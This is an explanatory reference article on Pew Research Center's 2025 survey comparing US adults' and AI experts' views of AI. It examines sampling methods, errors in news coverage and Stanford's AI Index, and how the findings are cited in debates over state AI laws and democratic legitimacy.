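# How Pew's findings on the gap between public and expert opinion of AI are used in policy debates

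## What did Pew measure, and what was Eileen Yam's part in it?

The Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan polling and research organisation in Washington, DC. It takes no policy positions and gets most of its money from its parent body, The Pew Charitable Trusts. Since 2021 it has regularly asked Americans about artificial intelligence (AI). In a report of 3 April 2025, it compared the public's answers with those of people who work on the technology. The specialists were far more hopeful about what AI would do for the country, the economy and working life, but majorities of both groups feared that the government would regulate it too little. Journalists, campaigners for AI safety, policymakers and critics have since used the comparison in arguments over how the United States should govern AI.

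Most of those arguments are based on an opinion gap, the difference between the share of AI experts and the share of US adults who gave a particular answer to a Pew question.

### Who did the work

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain et al., 2025) lists five primary researchers: Colleen McClain, Brian Kennedy, Jeffrey Gottfried, Monica Anderson and Giancarlo Pasquini. Eileen Yam comes first in a separate list, the research team, so calling the Pew study "Yam's survey" gets the credit wrong.

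Yam is Pew's director of science and society research and oversees its work on public views of new scientific developments. She came to polling from public health, with a doctorate from Johns Hopkins and two decades of research in more than 20 countries, according to her staff biography, Pew Research Center's *Eileen Yam*. She is relevant here because she has interpreted the figures, chiefly in a long podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and concentrates on risks from AI. The host, Rob Wiblin, recorded it on 25 September 2025.

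The interview covers three Pew reports, but only the one from April 2025 includes experts. The others cover workers and a later survey of the general public, so not every figure quoted from the interview can be compared with the expert results. For example, Yam says that 61% of Americans want more control over how AI is used in their lives, which comes from the later survey. In the April report, 55% of the public and 57% of experts wanted this, and those two figures can be compared directly.

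### How Pew chose the public sample

The public half of the study used the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Pew recruits them by drawing home addresses at random from a US Postal Service file, writing to each household and selecting the adult with the next birthday, so nearly every adult in the country has some chance of selection. Between 12 and 18 August 2024, Pew asked 5,961 panel members to take the survey, and 5,410 completed it, nearly all online.

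That is a response rate of 91%, though it counts only people already on the panel. Many households ignore the first letter, some people decline to join and others drop out later. McClain and colleagues put the cumulative response rate, which accounts for all these losses, at 3%.

Pew corrects much of this by weighting the answers. It knows from census surveys and other sources how American adults divide by age, sex, education, race and region, among other things, so it gives more weight to answers from groups that are underrepresented in the sample and less to answers from groups that are overrepresented. The weighted results have a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points, which means that chance in the selection of respondents should move a figure for the whole sample by no more than that 95 times in 100.

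### How Pew found the experts

No register of AI experts exists, so Pew built its own list. It worked with outside advisers to pick 21 AI-related conferences held in 2023 or 2024. They included large technical meetings such as NeurIPS and conferences on ethics, government, and AI in finance or health care. Researchers collected the names of everyone who presented or published at them and removed those who appeared to live abroad. This left 8,377 people, and Pew found email addresses for 7,933 of them.

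The first 600 invitations, sent in mid-August 2024, brought in very few completed surveys. Pew paused until the academic year had begun, rewrote the invitation and tested a $25 gift card on another 400 people. It kept the gift card, launched the full survey on 3 October and sent three reminders before the survey closed on 31 October. Pew screened respondents by asking whether their work or research related to AI and whether they lived in the United States, and 29 people failed the screening. Pew counted people on its list as AI experts if they answered yes to both questions. This definition includes philosophers who write about algorithmic fairness as well as engineers who train models.

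The survey was completed by 1,013 experts. Pew gives the response rate as 12% because it includes the 444 people whose addresses it never found; about 13% of those it could contact took part. Yam told 80,000 Hours that Pew "invited 1,000 of them", but that is roughly how many took part, and Pew invited many more.

Pew could not weight the experts' responses because the makeup of the AI expert population is unknown, so each response counts equally. The report gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points for the experts, which is easy to misread because it covers only the chance variation in a random sample. Pew did not select experts at random from the field, and the margin does not account for any difference in views between the 13% who replied and the 87% who did not.

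### Where the two groups differ and where they agree

The table shows the main public and expert results side by side. "Positive" combines the answers "very positive" and "somewhat positive". The questions about impact refer to the next 20 years.

| Answer | AI experts | US adults | Opinion gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be positive | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| Its impact on how people do their jobs will be positive | 73% | 23% | 50 |
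| Its impact on the economy will be positive | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% | 52 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% | 36 |
| Its impact on elections will be positive | 11% | 9% | 2 |
| Its impact on the news people get will be positive | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% | 4 |
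| Would like more control over how AI is used in my life | 57% | 55% | 2 |

While 17% of the public expected a positive impact, 35% expected a negative one, 33% expected good and bad in equal measure, and most of the rest were unsure. The jobs item is about how people do their work, not the number of jobs. Experts were much less optimistic about the number of jobs, with 39% expecting fewer and 19% expecting more, while 64% of the public expected fewer. Pew put the items on jobs, the economy, elections and news to only half of each sample, so about 500 experts answered each. The usual formula then gives a margin of error of a little over 4 points for the experts, which is small compared with the gaps of 48 and 50 points.

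Experts were more pessimistic than the public about some of AI's effects. More of them expected AI to harm elections (61% against 50%) and to lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%). The two groups agreed more closely on bias and regulation. In both groups, 55% were highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI, and 56% of experts and 58% of the public worried more about too little regulation than too much.

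In one popular comparison from Pew, 79% of experts thought people in the United States interact with AI several times a day or more, while 27% of adults said they did so themselves. This is not a gap in opinion, because the experts were estimating other people's behaviour and the public was describing its own. In the interview, Yam offered the contrast as a possible reason for the experts' optimism about productivity, since someone who sees AI everywhere has more chances to find it useful. She also pointed out that the experts study AI or work in the industry, and agreed with Wiblin that those who expected it to do harm might not have stayed. Both explanations are plausible, but neither survey tested them.

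Pew has a longer record of the public's answers to the question about excitement and concern. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by the summer of 2023 and has hardly changed since. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) again found 52% more concerned, with 9% more excited. For another report, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from the American Trends Panel in February 2026. Both surveys update only the public's answers, and the expert answers in the table date from August to October 2024.

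### How far the expert figures can be trusted

Pew has been open about the weakness of the expert sample. Every chart of expert answers in the report has a note that they represent only those who responded. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the study, Brian Kennedy answered "No" when asked whether the respondents represent all AI experts. He explained that Pew cannot be certain every part of the field is properly represented because there is no definitive source on its makeup. Yam made the same point to 80,000 Hours and added that the sample leaned young, with nearly eight in ten under 45 and 40% of them students, because many graduate students present papers at AI conferences.

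The report's appendix on who responded supports what Yam said. Of the experts, 40% were aged 18 to 29 and 39% were 30 to 44. Current students made up 40%. Two-thirds of the experts worked at a college or university and only 21% at a private company. 74% were men and 21% were women. Half were Asian, 32% White, 5% Hispanic and 2% Black.

Age, the feature that Yam and Wiblin discussed, makes very little difference to the headline result. Among the experts, 57% of the youngest group expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, as did 56% of the middle group and 54% of those aged 45 or over, so a sample with more senior people would have given nearly the same number. The shortage of company employees probably lowers the figure, if anything, since 63% of them were positive, compared with 55% of experts at universities. The effect of race is harder to judge. Yam said that Asian respondents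 were more receptive to AI in both surveys, but Pew had too few Black and Hispanic experts to publish expert results by race, so outsiders cannot calculate how the sample's racial makeup affected the result. Among the public, 31% of Asian adults (English speakers only) expected a positive impact, compared with 17% of all adults and 56% of the experts.

The imbalance between men and women among the experts affects the results. Among these experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI's impact on the country to be positive. By this reference's own estimate, not Pew's, a sample of half men and half women would have lowered the overall share from 56% to about 50%, and the gap with the public from 39 points to about 33. Even the female experts, at 36%, were more positive than men in the general public, at 22%.

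Non-response is the more serious worry, because there is no telling what the people who ignored Pew's emails think. It is possible, though, to work out what they would have to think for the gap to vanish:

- For all 7,933 people contacted to match the public's 17%, about 1,349 of them would have to be positive.
- Among the 1,013 who responded, 56% were positive, which is about 567 people.
- That leaves about 782 positive people among the 6,920 who did not complete the survey, or 11%.

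For the gap to disappear, the experts who didn't reply would have to be considerably less positive than the public, and about a fifth as likely to be positive as colleagues from the same conferences who did reply. It is hard to see why they would be. A smaller difference is quite possible, perhaps because enthusiasts are more willing to spend time on a survey about AI. If 30% of those who didn't reply were positive, the share for the whole list would be about 33%, and the gap would be 16 points, less than half of what Pew reported.

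The arithmetic covers only people on Pew's list, not specialists who neither published nor spoke at the 21 conferences. This makes the size of the gap uncertain, though its direction is not seriously in doubt. The data can't support claims that depend on the gap being exactly 39 points or a few points larger than another gap.

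## How do news reports and research digests present the gap?

In the subheading of their Pew web page, McClain and colleagues called the public and AI experts "far apart in their enthusiasm and predictions for AI" but similar in wanting more personal control and "worrying regulation will fall short". The first news reports included both points. A year later, when a Stanford report brought the figures back into the news, coverage largely left out the shared worry about regulation, and some journalists had begun to describe the gap as growing.

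### The first reports, April 2025

Early coverage led with the finding that 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. FingerLakes1, a local news site in New York State, reported these figures in *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) and added that 51% of the public and 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about AI.

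In *Americans See Lots of Reasons to Worry About AI, Pew Survey Finds*, published by the technology site CNET, Reed correctly described the expert sample as 1,013 people from 21 conferences and quoted Pew's sentence about both groups' worry over "lax government oversight". Reed also called the groups "virtually mirror images" on excitement and concern. That is fair, because about half of the public were more concerned than excited, about half of the experts were more excited than concerned, few people in either group took the opposite view, and 38% of each felt both equally. Reed's one real omission was not telling readers that Pew could not weight the experts' answers, or that those answers represent only the experts who replied.

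A Yahoo News article was less careful. The version carried by a Seattle television station, KIRO 7's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts* (2025), gave the expert sample as "nearly 100 experts", a tenth of its real size. A sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about 10 points instead of 3, so an attentive reader would have thought the expert figures less precise than they were. The same sentence described the experts as people who "work with, research or produce" popular AI models. Some did, but most worked at universities.

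The article did report the agreement on regulation, but altered it by saying both groups agreed that "current laws around AI don't go far enough". Pew had asked whether people worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. That question is about what the government will do, and Pew did not ask either group to judge existing laws.

A third error concerned how often Americans use AI. KIRO 7 reported that nearly 80% of experts thought people in the United States use it "almost constantly", and that 27% of non-experts said they did. But Pew had combined two answers, "almost constantly" and "several times a day". In 2024, 23% of the public said several times a day and only 4% said almost constantly, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). KIRO 7 also concluded that experts "grossly overestimate" AI's importance to the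 typical American. Pew's data cannot settle that, because people often don't notice the AI they use. Yam told 80,000 Hours that only about three in ten adults recognised all six common uses of AI that Pew listed in 2022, such as fitness trackers and spam detection.

Research digests could simply copy Pew's own headings. The Benton Institute, a nonprofit that follows communications policy, summarised McClain and colleagues in six points. One was that similar shares of the public and experts want more control and regulation.

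Yam has noticed reporters favouring a different number. She told 80,000 Hours that whenever she looked at coverage of "this poll", "reporters jump on the fact that 61% want ..." of AI in their lives. She was referring to the later survey, which did not include experts. In the earlier study, the desire for more control was among the points on which experts and the public agreed. When Wiblin asked how the two groups differed, Yam first mentioned their views on how people do their jobs and on the economy, the same two comparisons that Stanford's editors chose.

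### What Stanford's AI Index says

The *AI Index Report 2026*, published in April 2026, is a yearly compendium of data on AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Chapter 9 covers public opinion and draws on several surveys, including Pew's. Its highlights include the two pairs of figures above and a third, on medical care (84% against 44%). According to the chapter, the two groups "disagree on nearly everything about AI's future", except on harm to elections and to personal relationships.

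The chapter's text correctly dates the figures to Pew's "2024 survey", and a footnote gives the days on which each group answered. But the charts are labeled "Pew Research, 2025", the year of publication, so anyone who copies a chart without the text will make the expert answers look a year newer than they are. The chapter defines Pew's experts accurately but does not mention that their answers are unweighted.

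"Nearly everything" is too strong for the data underneath it. The chapter's main chart shows the share of each group expecting a positive impact in ten areas:

| Area | AI experts | US adults | Opinion gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| School education | 61% | 24% | 37 |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% | 28 |
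| The environment | 36% | 20% | 16 |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% | 15 |
| The criminal justice system | 32% | 19% | 13 |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |

Experts were more positive than the public in every row of the chart. But in half of the rows the gap was 16 points or less, and most experts, like most of the public, did not expect a positive impact. The highlight counts personal relationships as a point of agreement, although the gap was smaller on criminal justice and news. A short digest of the same chart on the website AI World did better, pointing out that the gaps on elections and news were narrow.

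The chapter's bigger distortion is that it omits Pew's finding that majorities of both the public and experts worried more about too little regulation than too much, so a journalist relying on the chapter alone would miss it. Stanford HAI instead took its American figures on regulation from a Civic Health and Institutions Project survey of the public in all 50 states, which did not compare the public with experts.

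One of the highlights also contains an error that exaggerates the gap between experts and the public. After giving Pew's figures on job losses, it says that experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. Those forecasts come from a separate panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The body of the chapter gives the experts' figure as 18%, and the accompanying chart shows a difference of 8.2 points. The 80% is evidently a misprint for 18%, and it increases the difference to 70 points.

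### Pairs that do not match

In the week of the AI Index's release, The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* (2026) reported that only 10% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, while 56% of experts "surveyed for the same report" expected it to have a positive impact on the country.

The 10% and the 56% answer different questions from different surveys. The 10% comes from June 2025, when Pew surveyed only the public. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026), a Pew digest that was circulating in March 2026, repeated the figure and is probably the study that The Next Web described as "published last month". The 56% comes from the expert survey of August to October 2024. The AI Index chapter does not present the two figures together.

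Pew had comparable figures for experts and the public on both questions. On excitement, the figures were 47% of experts and 11% of the public, a gap of 36 points. On impact, they were 56% and 17%, a gap of 39 points.

Comparing the experts' answer on impact with the public's answer on excitement suggests a gap of 46 points, which is 7 to 10 points wider than the gap when both groups answer the same question. The exaggeration is not very large relative to the real gap, but it matters because it comes from the wording of the questions. Among the experts, the positive share was 9 points higher on impact than on excitement. Someone can expect AI to do the country good on balance and still be as worried as excited about it.

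Two months later, The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* made the correct comparison, pairing the public's 17% with the experts' 56% and dating both figures to 2024.

A subtler mismatch occurs when a report takes both numbers from the same question but changes what the question was about. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* reported that 73% of experts and 23% of the public took a positive view of AI's impact on "the job market". Pew had asked about how people do their jobs. The number of jobs is closer to what most readers would understand by the job market, and 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected fewer jobs. That gap is 25 points, half the 50-point gap in The Decoder's figures. Stanford HAI had made this mistake more likely by introducing the 73% and 23% with the words "on jobs alone" and by listing "employment" among the areas with wide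 gaps.

### Has the gap widened?

The Next Web used "a widening gap" in its headline and "deepening disconnect" in the text. The AI Index chapter does not claim that the gap is growing. Its closest statement is that forecasting data show "even wider gaps" than opinion surveys do, which compares two kinds of question rather than two points in time.

To show that a gap has widened, a pollster must measure both groups at least twice. Pew has measured the experts once, and its 2026 surveys cover only the public. The record on excitement and concern therefore has six readings for one group and a single reading for the other:

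| Survey | Group | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | US adults | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | US adults | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | US adults | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | US adults | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| August–October 2024 | AI experts | 15% | 38% | 47% |
| June 2025 | US adults | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | US adults | 52% | 37% | 9% |

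Journalists can safely report that public concern has grown since 2021, but nearly all of the rise came more than a year before Pew finished questioning any experts. A change in the question's wording does not explain the rise. According to a note in the June survey results (Pew Research Center, 2026), the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and came with a short definition. Pew had dropped that version by December 2022, when the answers were almost the same as in 2021.

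The public's overall answer has barely moved since the expert survey. The share who are more concerned went from 51% to 52%, a change chance could easily produce given margins of error of 1.6 points in 2024 and 1.8 in 2026. The share expecting a positive impact went from 17% in August 2024 to 16% in February 2026, but the comparison is inexact because Pew asked about AI's impact on the United States in 2024 and on "society" in 2026. The share expecting a negative impact rose from 35% to 40%, and the new wording could account for some of that increase. Gottfried and colleagues list earlier results beside the questions they repeated but not beside this one, so they seem to have treated it as new.

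If the experts had given the same answers in 2026, the gap on positive impact would have grown from 39 points to 40. Nobody knows whether they would have. The gap would have shrunk if they had grown more worried, along with much of the public, and widened if they had grown more enthusiastic as the technology improved.

The total stayed steady, but views changed considerably within age groups. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47%. A reporter could accurately write that young Americans have become more wary of AI since the expert survey, but it is unknown whether young AI researchers have too.

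The best evidence for a widening gap is on job losses. Pew Research Center asked the public the same question in 2024 and 2026, and the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%. In 2024, 39% of experts expected the same, so the gap would have grown from 25 points to 32 if their views had not changed. The public has moved closer to the experts on another measure. Gottfried and colleagues found that 36% of adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, up from 27% in 2024, when 79% of experts thought that people interacted with it that often. Both comparisons use expert answers from 2024, and only a second expert survey could show which differences have grown.

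## Do the findings show public support for AI regulation?

Pew found that 58% of US adults and 56% of experts were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Only 21% of adults had the opposite concern. This shared worry is the Pew result most useful to people who want stricter oversight of AI, but much of the coverage in 2026 left it out. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, also found that majorities in both parties held this view, with 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans, counting independents who lean towards each party.

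According to the heading of its chart, Pew asked people whether, "thinking about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States", they were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating its use or not go far enough. People could also say they were unsure. McClain and colleagues report that 16% of adults and 21% of experts were unsure, but they have probably swapped the two figures. With 16% unsure, the public's answers add up to only 95%, since the other two answers received 58% and 21%. Pew Research Center (2025) recorded fewer than 1% of adults skipping other questions in the same survey, so skipped answers probably don't explain the missing 5%.

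The findings show that in the second half of 2024 far more people feared lax regulation than heavy regulation. The claim that Americans in both parties want the government to do more goes only slightly beyond that. Claiming their support for a particular bill goes much further, because the question mentioned no law, no cost and nothing that people might have to give up. Someone who wanted only a ban on faked videos of politicians could answer "not far enough", as could someone who wanted to require a licence for companies to train a large model. The question also mentioned only the US government, so the answers don't show whether people would rather have Congress or the states write the rules.

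### The fight over state AI laws

Congress spent much of 2025 debating whether to block state AI laws. In May, the House Energy and Commerce Committee added to a budget bill a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Federal preemption usually means that a national law overrides state laws, but this moratorium would have suspended them without putting federal rules in their place.

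The Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. By November, House Republican leaders were considering another attempt, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress. The idea returned in June 2026 in a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), a press release from the office of State Senator Michael Moore, announced a letter of protest from legislators in 42 states.

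Opponents of the 2025 moratorium often said that the public was on their side. Eight state legislators, including Gonzalez and Hester, cited Pew as evidence in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a joint letter with Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor. The letter said that a Pew survey had found 52% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI's potential, and that 67% "doubt that government oversight will be sufficient or timely". It concluded that the public was calling for meaningful oversight and that Congress should not prevent states from providing it.

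Neither figure comes from the April 2025 report. The 52% matches Pew's result from the summer of 2023, so the letter probably relied on an older survey. The 2025 report has no 67% figure, and its nearest results are the 58% who feared too little regulation and the 62% who lacked confidence in the government to regulate effectively.

The figures give the legislators' argument some support. The moratorium would have removed state rules without adding federal ones, and a public that fears too little regulation has an obvious reason to dislike that. The figures are much weaker evidence against a preemption law that comes with strong national standards. The letter's other statistic, the AI Policy Institute's finding that 82% of voters support a federal agency to regulate AI, fits the case for state power even less well.

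Official uses of Pew's data in this dispute seem to be few. Of seven letters, articles, reports and testimonies from the 2025 fight, only the state legislators' letter names Pew in its argument. Three others appeal to public opinion without it:

- Rotenberg, Hickok and Randolph (2025), in *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Short-Sighted and Ill-Conceived*, call the moratorium "clearly out of step with public opinion" and name no poll.
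- Keesing and Sunderland (2025), in *Critical Questions for the House Hearing Examining a Federal Restriction*, mention unnamed polling in which more than 75% of Americans wanted it to be illegal to influence elections with deepfakes, which are realistic AI fakes of people.
- A letter from dozens of House members, published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), relies on Gallup, which found that 80% of adults thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security.

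The remaining three argue from law, history and economics. Alvarez wants federal minimum standards that states can exceed. She warns against reading too much into the 99–1 vote, which the House members called a "clear, bipartisan message". She says that the moratorium failed because its sponsors drafted it badly and had to make it fit the rules for budget bills, and that many of the senators who voted against it would accept some other limit on state AI laws.

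The other two are testimonies from a House hearing in September 2025. Richards (2025), in *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards*, argued against preemption because state laws on privacy and data breaches had built the trust that let internet companies grow. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, argued for preemption. He counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, over 130 of them in New York, and said that conflicting rules would cost small companies most and let one or two large states set policy for everyone. He quoted three Democratic governors, from Colorado, Connecticut and New York, who had voiced similar worries.

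Pew's result doesn't contradict Thierer's position. He would let federal agencies oversee the safety of the most advanced models and was open to new federal rules on transparency and liability. A voter who told Pew that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI could agree with either him or Richards. Members of Congress also make this distinction. Representative Lori Trahan signed the House members' letter against a moratorium in November 2025 and seven months later was one of the two sponsors of the draft Great American AI Act.

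One poll did ask people to choose between federal and state government. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), says 52% preferred the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI. With a margin of error of 3.5 points, that is close to an even split. People can also want Congress to lead and still want their own state's laws to stand, so the result does not show support for forbidding the states to act.

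### Who would do the regulating?

People who oppose new rules can point to another result from the same Pew surveys: 62% of adults and 53% of experts had "not too much" confidence or none in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively. They can argue that if most people expect the government to regulate AI badly, their answers don't show that they want it to regulate more.

The word "effectively" weakens that argument. A person can lack confidence because they expect clumsy rules that hold back useful products, or because they expect Congress to do nothing, and Pew's question doesn't separate the two. One of the university experts Pew interviewed after the survey said of congressional hearings on AI that "they don't understand it at all" and doubted that Congress could bring in enough people who did. McClain and colleagues also quote the rest of the remark, in which the expert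 calls regulating AI "very important". Yam left that part out when she repeated the complaint from memory to 80,000 Hours.

In the survey's next question, 59% of adults and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, about as many as lacked confidence in the government to regulate it. Advocates of regulation can reply that even if distrust of the government counts against regulation, distrust of companies is a reason not to let them supervise themselves.

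Yam told 80,000 Hours that experts and the public both felt that "regulation needs to be there" but had little confidence in the government or industry to step up. She asked who, in that case, was supposed to do it.

This is right as a description of the totals. It is less certain that most individuals hold the whole combination of views, because separate majorities can consist of partly different people. By this reference's arithmetic, 62% and 59% add up to 121%, so at least 21% of adults lacked confidence in both the government and companies. The true share could be anywhere from 21% to 59%. Similarly, at least 20% both feared too little regulation and doubted that the government could regulate effectively. Pew could settle this by publishing how the answers overlap.

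The experts' views of companies also depend on where they work. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups' views of the government were closer. The third row of the table is this reference's calculation, not Pew's. It shows the result for a sample with equal numbers from the two sectors.

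| Group | Little or no confidence in companies | Little or no confidence in the government |
|---|---|---|
| Experts at universities | 60% | 56% |
| Experts at private companies | 39% | 48% |
| Even mix of the two | about 50% | 52% |
| All experts in the survey | 55% | 53% |
| US adults | 59% | 62% |

Pew's sample of experts leaned heavily towards universities, and an even mix of university and company respondents would not show a majority distrusting companies. "Most AI experts distrust AI companies" is therefore true of the people who answered Pew's survey, but it could easily be false of a sample drawn mainly from industry. An advocate would do better to quote the two sectors separately. Nearly four in ten respondents at private companies doubted that companies would behave responsibly, a striking figure that does not depend on how many of them Pew reached.

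### Party views since 2024

Pew repeated both confidence questions in February 2026. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of adults with little or no confidence in the government had risen from 62% to 67%, while the share for companies was still 59%. These totals were fairly stable, but the party that had been less confident was now the more confident one.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
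|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

In 2024, Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats about government regulation by 16 points, but by 2026 Democrats were more sceptical by 13 points. The parties had been equally sceptical about companies in 2024, but a 12-point gap had opened between them by 2026.

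In September 2025, Yam had told 80,000 Hours that AI seemed "a bit above the fray" in party politics, at least for now. The one partisan difference she mentioned was that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government. Those figures were from August 2024, and the parties had switched positions by the time she quoted them. In a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). More Democrats (54%) trusted the European Union to do so. That survey asked about trust and the others about confidence, so the percentages aren't comparable, but the difference between the parties is too large for the wording to explain.

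Her remark is more accurate about feelings toward the technology itself. In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. The share among Democrats was only 31% in 2021.

The most likely reason for the reversal is the change of president in January 2025. Pew ran its first survey under a Democratic administration and the later ones under a Republican one, and people tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it. If that explains the reversal, the confidence question measures opinion of whoever is in office as well as opinion of regulation. A figure from 2024 is not a reliable guide to how Democrats or Republicans view federal regulators in 2026.

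The reversal also weakens the argument that people who distrust the government must not want it to regulate. The 2024 findings fit that argument, because Republicans had less confidence in the government than Democrats and were less worried about lax regulation. But in early 2026 Democrats had less confidence than Republicans, and they were much more likely to tell Annenberg that the government had done too little.

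### What other polls have asked

Annenberg's main question on regulation gave people three choices, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". The 7-point difference from Pew's 58% doesn't show that demand for regulation grew, because the two surveys asked different questions. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had already done, while Pew did not. Pew also had no "about right" option, so satisfied people had to pick the likelier mistake or say they were unsure. Annenberg's 65% is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction because people who thought existing regulation was adequate could say so, and only a quarter did.

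The party figures were 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes this as majorities across the political spectrum, but the true Republican figure could be just under half, because the margin of error for Republicans alone is wider than the 3.5 points for the whole sample. The difference between Democrats and Republicans is 24 points, compared with 9 on Pew's question in 2024. Some of that may be real polarisation, but asking what "the government has done" also invites people to judge the administration. Even so, when Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Donald Trump in eight policy areas, answers were least partisan on AI regulation.

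Annenberg also checked whether only pessimists wanted more regulation. Among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83% said the government had done too little. The share was 57% among those who expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 43% among those who expected a very positive impact. This last group was only 7% of the sample, or about 90 people, so its figure is rough. Optimists were less likely to want more regulation, but many still did, which helps to explain how Pew's experts could be much more hopeful than the public and still share its worry about lax regulation.

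Advocates who need evidence of support for a specific measure have to use polls other than these two. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked about a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release. According to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 68% of respondents supported it, including 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents. Congress could enact this proposal, so the answers are more directly relevant to legislation than Pew's.

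People who agree that AI should be regulated can also disagree about how. In a May 2026 survey described in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), large majorities of Democrats (83%), independents (82%) and Republicans (77%) put protecting the public interest first. The same voters split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate its AI regulation with other countries. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act alone.

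## What do the findings say about who should decide on AI?

A decision has democratic legitimacy when its standing comes from the consent or participation of the people it binds. Critics can use one of Pew's widest opinion gaps to argue that the present course of AI lacks it. In 2024, 76% of experts thought that the growing use of AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally. Only 24% of the public thought so, while 43% expected harm and 33% were unsure. The argument runs like this:

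1. The people building AI expect to gain from it.
2. Most of the public does not expect to gain.
3. The public will have to live with the effects anyway.
4. People who have to live with the effects of a decision should have a say in it.
5. Experts should therefore not set the course of AI alone.

Pew's figures are mainly relevant to the first two premises. The first is only roughly right, because most of the experts Pew surveyed worked at universities rather than at the companies that build the largest models. The second is true as worded, but the stronger claim that most Americans expect AI to harm them is false.

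For the third premise, Yam told 80,000 Hours that people choose to buy a phone or open a browser but often encounter AI without knowing it. Wiblin added that declining to use AI doesn't help someone who loses their job to it. McClain and colleagues found that 59% of the public and 46% of experts felt they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives.

The fourth premise is a moral claim, so no survey could establish it. Pew takes no policy positions and doesn't make this claim. In Pew's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence*, Brian Kennedy gave a more modest reason for surveying both groups, which is that understanding their views is central to discussing AI's benefits and risks.

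### Who makes the argument

Nobody who cites Pew seems to go through all five steps of the argument. The state legislators who opposed the 2025 moratorium made part of it when they told Congress that a worried public wanted oversight. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) calls for more public dialogue about AI and cites Pew's finding that experts and the public both want more regulation. Most of its evidence comes from its own survey of 4,260 AI researchers around the world, about a quarter of them in the United States.

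Aaronson and Moreno (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Lost in Translation*, though they take their evidence of public concern from pollsters other than Pew. They say officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in AI, and who often have a direct interest in how governments regulate it. They also studied how Australia, Colombia and the United States asked for public comments on AI. The American consultation, on whether companies should release the inner workings of their models for anyone to use, drew 326 comments. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that such consultations are unlikely to build legitimacy, because few people take part and officials don't visibly respond to those who do.

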